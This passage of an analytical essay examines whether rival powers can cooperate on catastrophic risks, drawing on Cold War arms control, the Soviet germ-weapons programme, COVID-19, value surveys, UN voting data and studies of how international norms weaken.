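The reasons the collusion began are less certain. Coe and Vaynman trace it to French policy in NATO and the Soviet quarrel with China. In a review for ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany and to the near-equality of the two arsenals. All these explanations rest on strategic interests.

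More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only four now have them besides the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty does not fully explain this, because the weapons are expensive and many capable states rely on American protection. Its inspectors checked only the material that governments declared, and before 1991 they missed a secret programme in Iraq. The superpowers also did not always apply the non-proliferation norm they had written. Jones points out that they never treated the Indian or Pakistani programme as a common concern.

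### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention had the broadest norm of the Cold War agreements and the weakest verification. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it bans the weapons for everybody. Most major powers had already accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using germ weapons in war. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after a review found that they added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons. Cheap germ weapons might also help weaker states threaten stronger ones. The Soviet government at first insisted that the same treaty cover chemical weapons, but dropped this demand in 1971. The convention opened for signature in 1972.

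The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments knew that the ban was hard to verify but accepted it, partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value.

Soviet leaders evidently valued biological weapons more highly. Shortly after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, their government expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the programme in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had few details of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director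 of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the convention.

Ken Alibek, former deputy director of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, recalls in *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme turned smallpox into a weapon. The Soviet Union had donated most of the vaccine for the eradication campaign, yet it was preparing to use the virus, and people would have been more vulnerable to it once vaccination had stopped. Alibek also writes that he assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no evidence of it. The Biological Weapons Convention had given him no reason to expect American restraint, because nobody could check compliance.

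The United States appears to have complied, and most other members probably did too. But a government that sees little use for a weapon does not need a norm to give it up, so their compliance is weak evidence that the norm restrained them.

### COVID-19

Governments also had an agreed norm when COVID-19 appeared. The International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members revised in 2005, require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency. The WHO can ask a government for information but cannot send investigators into a country without its consent.

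Scientists shared some information about COVID-19 faster than their governments did. Police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues about the disease at the end of December 2019, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January 2020. But Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome earlier that month, which allowed researchers abroad to begin designing vaccines at once.

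Every country wanted the COVID-19 pandemic to end, but each also wanted to secure scarce supplies for its own people and avoid blame. The United States accused the WHO of favouring China and halted its funding for a time. According to CSIS, WHO staff had been trying to get more information from a reluctant Chinese government without losing contact with it, and critics judged them too conciliatory. The Security Council did not call for a worldwide pause in armed conflicts until July 2020, because China and the United States disagreed over whether the text should mention the WHO. COVAX, a vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

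Countries that share values can also fail to cooperate. In March 2020, Germany banned exports of protective equipment, even to Italy, where hospitals were overwhelmed. Both countries belonged to the European Union and shared many values, a single market and a common court.

Cooperation on outbreaks has depended more on where the disease began than on how well the great powers were getting along. Jones sees an early warning in the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, when the Chinese government distrusted outside help and fought references to the disease's Chinese origin. In 2014, more than 100 countries co-sponsored an American resolution on the West African Ebola outbreak, even though the West's relations with powers such as Russia and China were worsening. Neither superpower had smallpox at home in 1967, so the eradication campaign mostly exposed failures in other countries. In 2020, an honest account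 of the Covid-19 outbreak would have embarrassed China, one of the great powers whose cooperation was needed.

### Why some agreements held

The Soviet Union essentially kept the test ban but secretly broke the ban on germ weapons, though it had the same ideology when it signed both. The next table compares what a government could gain by breaking each rule with the chance that others would notice. The ratings are rough judgements.

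| Agreement | Gain from breaking it secretly | Chance that others would notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | Very small | High | Eradication |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Moderate | High | Superpowers moved their tests underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large for a few members | Moderate | Most members complied, but a few cheated |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Large, in the Soviet view | Low | Large secret Soviet programme |
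| Health regulations, early 2020 | Less blame and disruption for a few weeks | High, but only after a delay | Late and incomplete reporting |

Cheating was worst where the gain looked large and detection was unlikely, as we would expect if states weigh the gain from cheating against the risk of being caught. The breadth of the norm had no obvious effect on compliance. The superpowers followed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a narrow rule that still allowed them to test underground. The Biological Weapons Convention condemned a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union, which had the most of them, ignored it.

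The Cold War rivals reached agreement in every case despite their opposed ideologies. Most of the agreements came about partly because both sides feared the same thing (fallout, imported disease or a nuclear-armed West Germany), and in every case both sides accepted at least one specific norm. The cases are therefore evidence that cooperation does not require a common moral outlook, but they are consistent with the more modest claim that shared norms on the issue itself make cooperation easier.

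Jones is more pessimistic, arguing that great powers' interests in global threats align closely only in extreme conditions. For example, all of them want to avoid catastrophic climate change, but short of catastrophe, each prefers a different policy. Russia's government depends on selling oil and gas, and India still needs to industrialise and bring modern energy to hundreds of millions of people. Likewise, the powers oppose terrorism and nuclear proliferation in general, but in a particular country they support whichever side suits their security.

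Jones's best example of cooperation is the 2008 financial crisis. The United States and China both stood to lose heavily, and central banks could act quickly and out of public view. China also rejected a Russian proposal to use the crisis against the dollar. But relations between Washington and Beijing were fairly good at the time, and China was doing well within the existing order. Jones doubts that governments can count on these conditions in another crisis.

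Extreme danger seems neither necessary nor sufficient for rivals to cooperate. Smallpox was not an emergency for either superpower in 1967, but they worked together to eradicate it because the campaign cost little and offered both of them prestige. COVID-19 was an emergency for everyone, yet rival powers did not cooperate. What each government would have to give up, admit or share also matters, and a crisis can make those concessions harder as well as making cooperation more valuable.

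Jones wants governments to treat global threats as they treated arms control in the Cold War, assuming distrust and requiring independent verification in any agreement. He does not expect success on one issue to improve relations on others. Thomson (2023), a former British diplomat, is more hopeful and argues that rivals have reduced nuclear risks "in bad times as well as good". He cites a joint statement in January 2022 in which the five recognised nuclear powers called avoiding war between them one of their foremost responsibilities. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and made nuclear threats, so the statement is stronger evidence that rivals can agree on a text than that the text restrained them. Thomson credits pressure from the United States, China and India with making President Putin draw back from those threats in October 2022.

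### Do norms decide what counts as an interest?

Constructivists would object that interests explain less than they seem to, because norms may already have shaped what a government wants. In *National Interests in International Society* (1996), Martha Finnemore showed that many states set up science ministries after UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, promoted them as something a modern state should have. Even countries with hardly any scientists created them, so domestic need is a poor explanation.

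The American change of mind about smallpox gives this reply some support. The United States was spending money to keep the disease out in both 1958 and 1965, so this part of its interest in eradication had hardly changed. But epidemiologists had come to see smallpox as a better target than malaria, and Johnson's advisers were worried about how poorer countries saw the United States. Helping to eradicate smallpox could improve America's reputation only if those countries believed that rich states ought to help. Woods could answer that Johnson needed only to know what other governments valued, not to share those values, and the historical record fits both accounts.

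The end of atmospheric testing is equally hard to interpret. France and China never signed the test ban but eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere, as it required. France announced the end of its atmospheric tests in 1974, after protests across the Pacific and legal action by Australia and New Zealand at the International Court of Justice. The norm may have influenced both countries even though they had never formally accepted it, but they could already test underground, so they gave up little by stopping.

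The biological weapons case comes closest to a decisive test. Soviet leaders publicly accepted the ban but still wanted the weapons, so accepting the norm did not change their interests. They also worked hard to hide the programme. Like the spies who pose as diplomats in Krasner's example, they broke the rule without challenging it, presumably because exposure would have harmed them. The norm affected what they could admit to much more than what they did. A constructivist can plausibly reply that they had never internalised the norm, but this reply is useful only if there is evidence of internalisation other than compliance.

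The argument from interests has the same weakness. If every agreement is taken as proof that the parties had a common interest, and every failure as proof that they did not, no case could count against the argument. In 2020, for example, governments had a strong common interest in early warning and a competing interest in avoiding blame. Calling avoiding blame their "real" interest because they acted on it does not explain why they did so.

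None of these cases can settle the dispute. A better test would be a case where a norm changed while the material costs and benefits stayed the same, with records of what officials thought before they decided.

### Agreements that never happened

These cases are also a poor sample. Historians write more about treaties than about talks that produced nothing, and people who want rivals to cooperate look for precedents. The CSIS smallpox study, for example, opens a series on past cooperation between rivals, and the series is intended to help the United States and China work together. Readers can learn from such a series which methods have worked, but not how often they work.

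Rivals have often failed to cooperate on catastrophic risks. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, even though both governments said they wanted to abolish atomic weapons, because the plan would have required it to accept inspections and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Talks on banning all nuclear tests also failed in 1963, producing only a partial ban.

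Studying only successful negotiations cannot show whether shared norms help rivals cooperate. Suppose, as an invented example, that rivals negotiated over catastrophic risks 100 times and succeeded 20 times, and that they shared a norm on the issue in 16 of the 20 successes. Someone who studied only the successes would find a shared norm in 80 per cent of them and might conclude that norms are important. But if the rivals also shared a norm in 64 of the 80 failures, the success rate was 20 per cent both with a shared norm (16 of 80) and without one (4 of 20), so the norm made no difference. If they shared a norm in only 20 of the failures, the success rate was 44 per cent with a shared norm (16 of 36) and 6 per cent without one (4 of 64).

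States also choose what successful treaties require. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply because a treaty requires little that they would not have done anyway. The United States gave up germ weapons before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty left the superpowers free to keep testing underground. Compliance with such treaties therefore doesn't show how rivals would behave under a treaty that required a large sacrifice.

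Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem because their data include states that refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or broke it. A similar record of failed negotiations, including the norms the parties shared at the start of each, would be better evidence about norm overlap than another history of a successful treaty.

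## Are countries' values and foreign-policy positions moving apart?

Evidence on whether countries now have less common ground for negotiation comes from surveys of what the public considers right or important and from records of how governments vote at the United Nations. Public values and government votes can change separately. A new government can change its country's votes within weeks, while public beliefs usually change over decades, and most citizens have never heard of the resolutions their diplomats support.

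### What people value

The World Values Survey, an international research programme, has surveyed representative samples of adults in seven waves since 1981. By 2022 it had interviewed 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. Every wave included the same 40 questions about values, such as which qualities people want children to learn, whether divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified, and how much confidence people have in churches.

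Researchers can measure whether countries are moving apart on a survey question by converting the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaging them for each country and calculating the standard deviation of those averages in each wave. If three countries average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in one wave and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in a later one, the overall average stays at 0.5 but the standard deviation doubles.

By this measure, countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on whether homosexuality can be justified, where variation between countries rose by 141 per cent from the first wave to the last. Variation rose by 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. The other three of the seven questions with the most divergence were about divorce, suicide and abortion. All seven concern how far individuals may depart from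 what their family, religion or community expects of them, and none concerns war, disease or technology.

These percentages exaggerate the general trend. Across all 40 questions, the standard deviation rose by about 0.004 per wave, or roughly 0.024 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and most recent surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Other countries moved in the same direction but still grew further apart. Between 2000 and 2020, the average score for accepting homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

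Much of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. On the seven questions above, Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved towards personal freedom, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Countries within the same region became more alike, and geographical closeness now predicts similar values much better than it did in the 1980s.

The divergence has also slowed. Most of the divergence on the seven questions had happened by the fifth wave, in the late 2000s. Among 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. Because the countries are the same throughout, the increase can't be explained by the survey adding more unusual countries over time.

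In the spatial model, the survey mostly measures distance along a different line from the one where a treaty on dangerous viruses would lie. An Australian and a Pakistani official can disagree completely about divorce and still both want laboratories to keep a virus contained. These differences in values could still do harm indirectly, because politicians can use them to present another country as an enemy. Russia's government, for example, has described its war in Ukraine as a struggle against Western values.

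### What people think about the risks

Surveys that ask about a particular danger come closer to measuring shared norms. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. Eighty-six per cent thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month. People in richer countries tended to be less willing to give.

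People in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots would give 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent. The true share is just above the two-thirds confidence that restraint required in the assurance game, while the average guess is well below it. The payoffs in that game were invented, but the comparison suggests how people who would contribute if others did might hold back because they wrongly expect others not to. Telling them the true share could then help without changing anyone's values.

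Nobody collected the 1 per cent, however, so respondents could say yes without paying it. The guesses were also about compatriots, so they are not evidence of whether people misjudge foreigners, which matters more for cooperation between states. The United Nations Development Programme's *Peoples' Climate Vote* (2024) asked more directly about other countries. Of more than 73,000 people in 77 countries, 86 per cent wanted countries to work together on climate change even if those countries disagreed about matters such as trade and security.

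Public opinion on AI is less settled. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI*. A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16 per cent in South Korea to about half in the United States and Italy. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

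A larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation. So people may agree that AI needs limits and still distrust the governments best placed to set them. Neither result measures concern about catastrophe, because someone who worries about AI in daily life may be thinking of jobs or false information. Pew's sample also left out China and Russia, whose governments would matter greatly to an agreement on dangerous AI.

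At least on climate change, these surveys show no divide as large as the one over homosexuality. But each survey covers only one point in time, so none can show whether publics are moving closer together or further apart on these risks.

### How researchers turn votes into positions

The simplest way to compare governments is to count how often they vote alike. But if the United States and Brazil agree on 70 of 100 resolutions one year and 50 of 100 the next, the count doesn't show which government changed its position. Both may have kept their positions and voted on more divisive resolutions in the second year.

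Voeten developed the standard solution with Michael Bailey and Anton Strezhnev in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). In their model, each government's vote on a resolution depends on a score:

Z = βθ + e

θ is the state's ideal point that year, β is how strongly the resolution divides states along the main line of disagreement, and *e* stands for everything else that affects the vote. A state votes yes if Z is below a first threshold, abstains if Z is between the first threshold and a second one, and votes no if Z is above the second. Researchers then use a computer to find the ideal points, thresholds and values of β that best account for the recorded votes.

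If a resolution has a β of 1 and thresholds of 0.5 and 1, then, ignoring *e*, a state with an ideal point of 0.2 votes yes, one at 0.7 abstains and one at 1.5 votes no. If the first state votes no the following year, either its ideal point has moved or the resolution's β or thresholds have changed. But the General Assembly readopts many resolutions every year in almost the same words. For these, researchers can hold β and the thresholds fixed, so a changed vote is evidence that the state's ideal point has moved.

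### Who moved

In early 2026 the Guardian reported that governments had voted less often with the United States and more often with China since President Trump returned to office. Its analysis, based on a report by the research company Focaldata, concluded that the world was moving closer to China. Voeten disagreed in *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (Good Authority, 2026). He counted how many votes each government had changed on repeated resolutions and found that the United States had switched 12 in 2025, its most in any single year. By contrast, 104 countries, including its main allies, had switched none, and most of the others had switched one or two.

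Many of the American switches were on arms control, development aid and human rights. The United States also took isolated positions on new resolutions, including a vote with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against naming Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine. Argentina was the other country that stood out, after Javier Milei became president. Hungary and Paraguay also shifted towards the United States. Most of the fall in agreement in 2025 therefore came from changes in American positions. A sudden change in American public values is unlikely to explain this, because values rarely change so fast and the government had just changed.

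Votes in the autumn of 2026 complicate this conclusion. Every year Cuba puts forward a resolution against the American embargo, and the table shows how support for the resolution has fallen.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 | 21 |

This time countries moved towards the United States. Bloomberg's *US Wins Over 23 More Countries in UN Vote Against Cuba Embargo* reports that Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea were among those that switched to abstaining, while Czechia, Lithuania and Slovenia voted against the resolution. Colombia, Ecuador and Costa Rica, all governed by allies of President Trump, also voted against it. American diplomats had campaigned unusually openly for these votes.

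The lost votes do not mean that 35 more governments approve of the embargo. UA.News' *UN General Assembly calls on US to lift Cuba embargo* (2026) reports that Chile and Peru said they abstained because of the human rights situation in Cuba, and that the European Union still objected to the effect of American sanctions outside the United States. Governments may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. One resolution cannot overturn Voeten's count for 2025, but it is a reason not to assume that every country except the United States will keep its current position.

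Allies have moved away from the American position as well as toward it. Brangwin notes in *UN voting patterns reflect the changing geopolitical landscape* that Australia went from opposing or abstaining on resolutions on the occupied Palestinian territories to supporting them.

### From 141 votes for Ukraine to 79

*Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (Wessel and Deen, 2026) tracks eleven resolutions that supported Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion. The first received 141 votes in March 2022, and the last received 79 in December 2025. This fall looks like better evidence of a general drift, but the two resolutions had different subjects. The first demanded that Russia stop using force and withdraw, while the last was an annual resolution on human rights in the occupied territories. The next table separates the two kinds of resolution.

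| Subject | Date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian withdrawal | March 2022 | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| Russian withdrawal | February 2023 | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| Russian withdrawal | February 2025 | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| Human rights in occupied territories | December 2022 | 82 | 14 | 80 |
| Human rights in occupied territories | December 2025 | 79 | 16 | 73 |
| Human rights in occupied territories (committee vote) | November 2026 | 77 | 17 | 73 |

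Support for the human rights resolution has hardly changed since the first year of the full-scale war. The latest figure comes from a Ukrainian news report, LB.ua's *На засіданні Генасамблеї ООН проголосували за проєкт резолюції* (2026), and is for the committee vote, which includes all members and precedes the vote in the full assembly. Support for the resolution on withdrawal, however, fell by about a third. The 2025 vote took place during a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, and the United States voted no and proposed its own text. Wessel and Deen suggest that several governments followed the American lead or did not want to choose between the two, though they could not establish each government's motives. The United States later returned to voting yes.

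Support for a resolution depends heavily on its subject, as two votes in 2022 show. In October, 143 states voted to condemn Russia's attempted annexation of four Ukrainian regions. In November, only 94 voted for a resolution saying that Russia should pay reparations. This drop is slightly larger than the one between 2023 and 2025 in votes for resolutions on withdrawal, yet it is hard to believe that 49 governments had changed their view of the war in five weeks.

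Some governments seem to have changed their positions. Many Latin American, Middle Eastern and African states that used to vote for Ukraine now abstain, and six African states, among them Niger and Sudan, went from mostly abstaining to voting no. Wessel and Deen attribute such positions partly to resentment of Western dominance, but think practical reasons may matter more, such as the need for Russian grain and fertiliser, old ties with Moscow or a wish to keep trading. A government can abstain for any of these reasons and still believe that states should not conquer their neighbours.

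The count also gives every state equal weight. The states that voted yes in 2022 produced about three-quarters of the world's economic output but never included a majority of its population, because China and India abstained.

### What the recorded votes leave out

Coggins and Morse (2024), in *At the United Nations, the United States May Not Be as Isolated*, report that governments adopt 70 to 80 per cent of resolutions without a vote, and that nearly a quarter of all recorded votes since the Cold War have concerned Israel and the Palestinians. Recorded votes therefore give a lot of weight to the subjects on which the United States is most isolated. In a hypothetical session of 300 resolutions, governments adopt 225 by consensus and vote on 75. Two governments that vote the same way on 30 of those 75 agree on 40 per cent of recorded votes but 85 per cent of all resolutions.

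Consensus can also hide disagreement. Coggins and Morse listed human rights in North Korea and the trade in small arms among their examples of texts on which the United States had joined a consensus. Both went to a vote in 2026. Only the United States broke from the consensus on small arms, voting against a text that 178 countries supported, according to *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

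The North Korean case was different. *U.S. forces first vote in a decade on North Korea human rights* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that the United States asked for the vote, the first in the committee since consensus adoption began in 2016, and then abstained. The result was 95 for, 14 against and 58 abstentions, so more than 70 governments that had let the resolution pass every year were unwilling to vote for it. American diplomats said their view of North Korea had not changed. They objected to a passage about referring the country to the International Criminal Court, with which the Trump administration was in open conflict. A researcher who looked only at the vote might conclude that the United States had softened towards North Korea.

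The choice of votes also changes the results. Data published with *Fragmentation?*, a US Federal Reserve note, place each country on a scale with China at −1 and the United States at 1. For 2021, using all votes, Britain is at 0.53 and Austria at −0.31. Counting only economic votes moves Britain closer to the United States, at 0.85, and Austria closer to China, at −0.62. Dropping all votes from before 1990 makes almost no difference to either country's position.

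The same data show large changes in only two years. Between 2021 and 2023, Sweden's score rose from −0.24 to 0.26 and Chile's from −0.96 to −0.46. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the resolutions about it, probably account for part of this. But the scale fixes the United States and China at its ends, so a shift in either of them would look like movement by everyone else. The same problem led Voeten to rely on repeated resolutions.

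Placing countries on a single line also cannot represent coalitions that change with the subject. In November 2026 Egypt proposed removing the words "sexual orientation or gender identity" from a resolution on unlawful killings. *Chcieli wykreślić ofiary LGBT z ważnej rezolucji* (2026), a report in the Polish tabloid Super Express, says that the United States voted for the removal alongside Russia, Iran, China and North Korea. The proposal failed by 69 votes to 74, while a similar one in 2024 failed by 47 to 78. The United States accounts for only one of the 22 additional votes for removal. Governments are closely divided on the subject on which publics have diverged most.

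Governments may reverse changes in their positions. The United States switched seven votes in 2018 and 2019, during President Trump's first term, and the Biden administration reversed five of them in 2021. A similar reversal after 2029 would move the United States back towards its old position, and another election could undo that. A government's position in one year, favourable or not, is therefore a poor guide to its support for a treaty meant to last decades.

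### Votes on the risks themselves

The General Assembly also votes on specific dangers. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that 150 states voted in October 2026 for Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained, so at least four of the five recognised nuclear powers did not support a text that calls on them to meet their disarmament obligations. The main division on this subject is between states that have nuclear weapons and states that do not, which neither the values survey nor a general ideal point would predict.

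A month later, on 25 November, a committee approved a draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union had objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The draft covered non-military uses, and the dispute was largely over what the UN should do, so the vote is weak evidence of whether governments agree that some AI is dangerous.

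Security Council votes differ from General Assembly votes because the Council's resolutions can bind states and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Brangwin counts 57 resolutions and one vetoed draft in 2021, compared with 46 resolutions and seven vetoed drafts in 2024. Most of the drafts vetoed in 2024 concerned Gaza, Palestinian membership of the UN or Sudan, but Russia vetoed one on North Korea's weapons programmes and another on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space. These vetoes are more direct evidence about catastrophic risk than hundreds of General Assembly votes, although seven drafts are too few to establish a trend.

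Disagreements about personal freedom can still hinder cooperation on a danger if negotiators address both in the same text. In October 2026 the General Assembly voted on a declaration about preparing for pandemics. PJ Media's *Trump Administration Forces UN Vote Discrediting Abortion and Gender Ideology* (2026), an article on a conservative American site that supports the administration's position, reports that only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted no. The American government objected to the declaration's wording on sexual and reproductive health because it feared UN agencies would read it as endorsing abortion. The article also calls the declaration a power grab by the World Health Organization, so hostility to the WHO may have mattered at least as much.

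The United States made similar objections in July, when only it and Israel opposed a declaration on urban development that 148 states supported. *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the United States objected to passages on sanctions, climate change and gender, and that its delegate thought the text should have been a practical one on planning and housing. Supporters of such passages would answer that women's health belongs in any serious plan for a pandemic. Either way, we can't infer from a government's vote against a whole declaration whether it rejects the part about disease.

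## Are the norms that restrain catastrophic risks weakening?

Votes are only part of the evidence on whether a norm is weakening, because a government can vote against a declaration on pandemics and still report outbreaks promptly, or vote for it and conceal them. *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (Simmons and Jo, 2019) reports that researchers now tend to combine three kinds of evidence: the rules states have accepted, how states behave, and how others react to a violation. The institutions behind a norm, such as courts and inspectorates, are a fourth kind. The review chapter *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) points out that scholars who rely on different measures have often reached competing conclusions.

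### How to judge a norm's strength

A breach alone does not show that a norm has declined. In August 2013 Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve gas. The government denied responsibility. Within weeks, facing American threats of air strikes and Russian pressure, it joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. The denial and other governments' reaction both suggest that the norm was still strong. The attack would have been evidence of decline if other governments had ignored it or argued that sarin was an ordinary weapon. Syrian forces later used chemical weapons again, and in 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

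Official agreement can make a norm look stronger than it is, as the Soviet signature on the germ-weapons ban did. Simmons and Jo recommend also looking at how varied a norm's supporters are, because supporters with different interests are unlikely to abandon it at the same time. Suppose 100 states each have a 10 per cent chance of abandoning a norm in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, about ten will leave, and the chance of losing half is practically zero. If they would all leave for the same reason, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all 100.

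Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and after it invaded Ukraine they decided they might need mines. Most of the other members faced no such threat and stayed.

### Disputes that weaken a norm

PRIF's *The Link between Contestation and Norm Robustness* recounts a long disagreement among scholars about whether disputing a norm always weakens it or can strengthen it by making people restate why it matters. The answer may depend on what the dispute is about. In application contestation, governments accept a norm but disagree about whether or how it applies to a case, as when an official says that a harsh interrogation was not torture. In validity contestation, they reject the norm's core claim, as when an official says that governments may torture terrorists.

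*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms are likely to weaken when their validity is disputed but remain robust when the dispute is about how to apply them, provided that it does not become permanent. The study compared four recent cases with two historical ones. The recent cases were the prohibition of torture, the moratorium on commercial whaling, the duty to prosecute the worst international crimes, and the "responsibility to protect", under which other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. The historical cases were the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels.

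In the recent cases, challengers shifted to contesting the validity of norms because of how fair they perceived international institutions' procedures to be. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. Whaling illustrates the shift. For decades Japan hunted whales under an exemption for scientific research, which left the ban on commercial hunting in place. In 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial hunting, and the following year Japan left the commission and resumed commercial hunting.

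There are only six cases, and none concerns a weapon of mass destruction or a disease. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government may openly reject a norm only after it has stopped wanting to follow it, and the rejection would then be a symptom of the norm's decline.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, doubt that norms often disappear. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the requirement to declare war. They found that these norms had instead become obsolete, been replaced or been modified. In their view, norms can survive widespread non-compliance because they belong to larger structures of rules, and they disappear only when the activity they govern disappears.

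For catastrophic risks, a norm's survival in this sense is not very reassuring. The norm against germ weapons could survive as an idea while several governments secretly broke it, and one release could kill millions of people. Percy and Sandholtz's argument is also hard to refute, because almost any change to a norm can count as modification. It is a good reason not to declare a norm dead after each violation, but judging norms on catastrophic risks requires giving more weight to how governments behave than Percy and Sandholtz do.

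Related norms may also protect one another. In *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, Lantis and Wunderlich (2018) compared nuclear disarmament, one of several norms in the non-proliferation regime, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which is not part of a regime. Their results suggest that a cluster of norms can last even when challengers weaken one of them, especially if the cluster is cohesive and backed by strong institutions and binding law.

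### Nuclear weapons: use and limits

Nuclear restraint is a cluster of norms, some stronger than others. It includes norms against using, spreading and testing nuclear weapons, and norms in favour of limiting and eventually eliminating them.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers still endorse restraint. On 19 November 2026, Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but it sets no date, numerical target or method of inspection.

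The sentence about nuclear war is identical to one in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), which Britain and France also joined. The 2022 statement added that nuclear weapons should serve only to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. The Shenzhen declaration leaves this out, but the omission may mean little because the declaration covers four subjects in a few lines.

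Military planning has moved further than these statements. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that in 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. Under the new doctrine, Russia may treat an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear power as a joint attack by both. The same report cites an NBC story from August 2026 that the Pentagon was studying a strategy with more emphasis on short-range nuclear weapons. These changes enlarge the exceptions to the norm without rejecting it. Public willingness to accept nuclear strikes in survey experiments is not evidence of a recent change either, since it was already high in 2015.

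The norm of limiting the largest arsenals is in worse condition because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed each to inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further.

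*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. Those six months ended in August. Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but according to Russia, the United States had not replied as of October.

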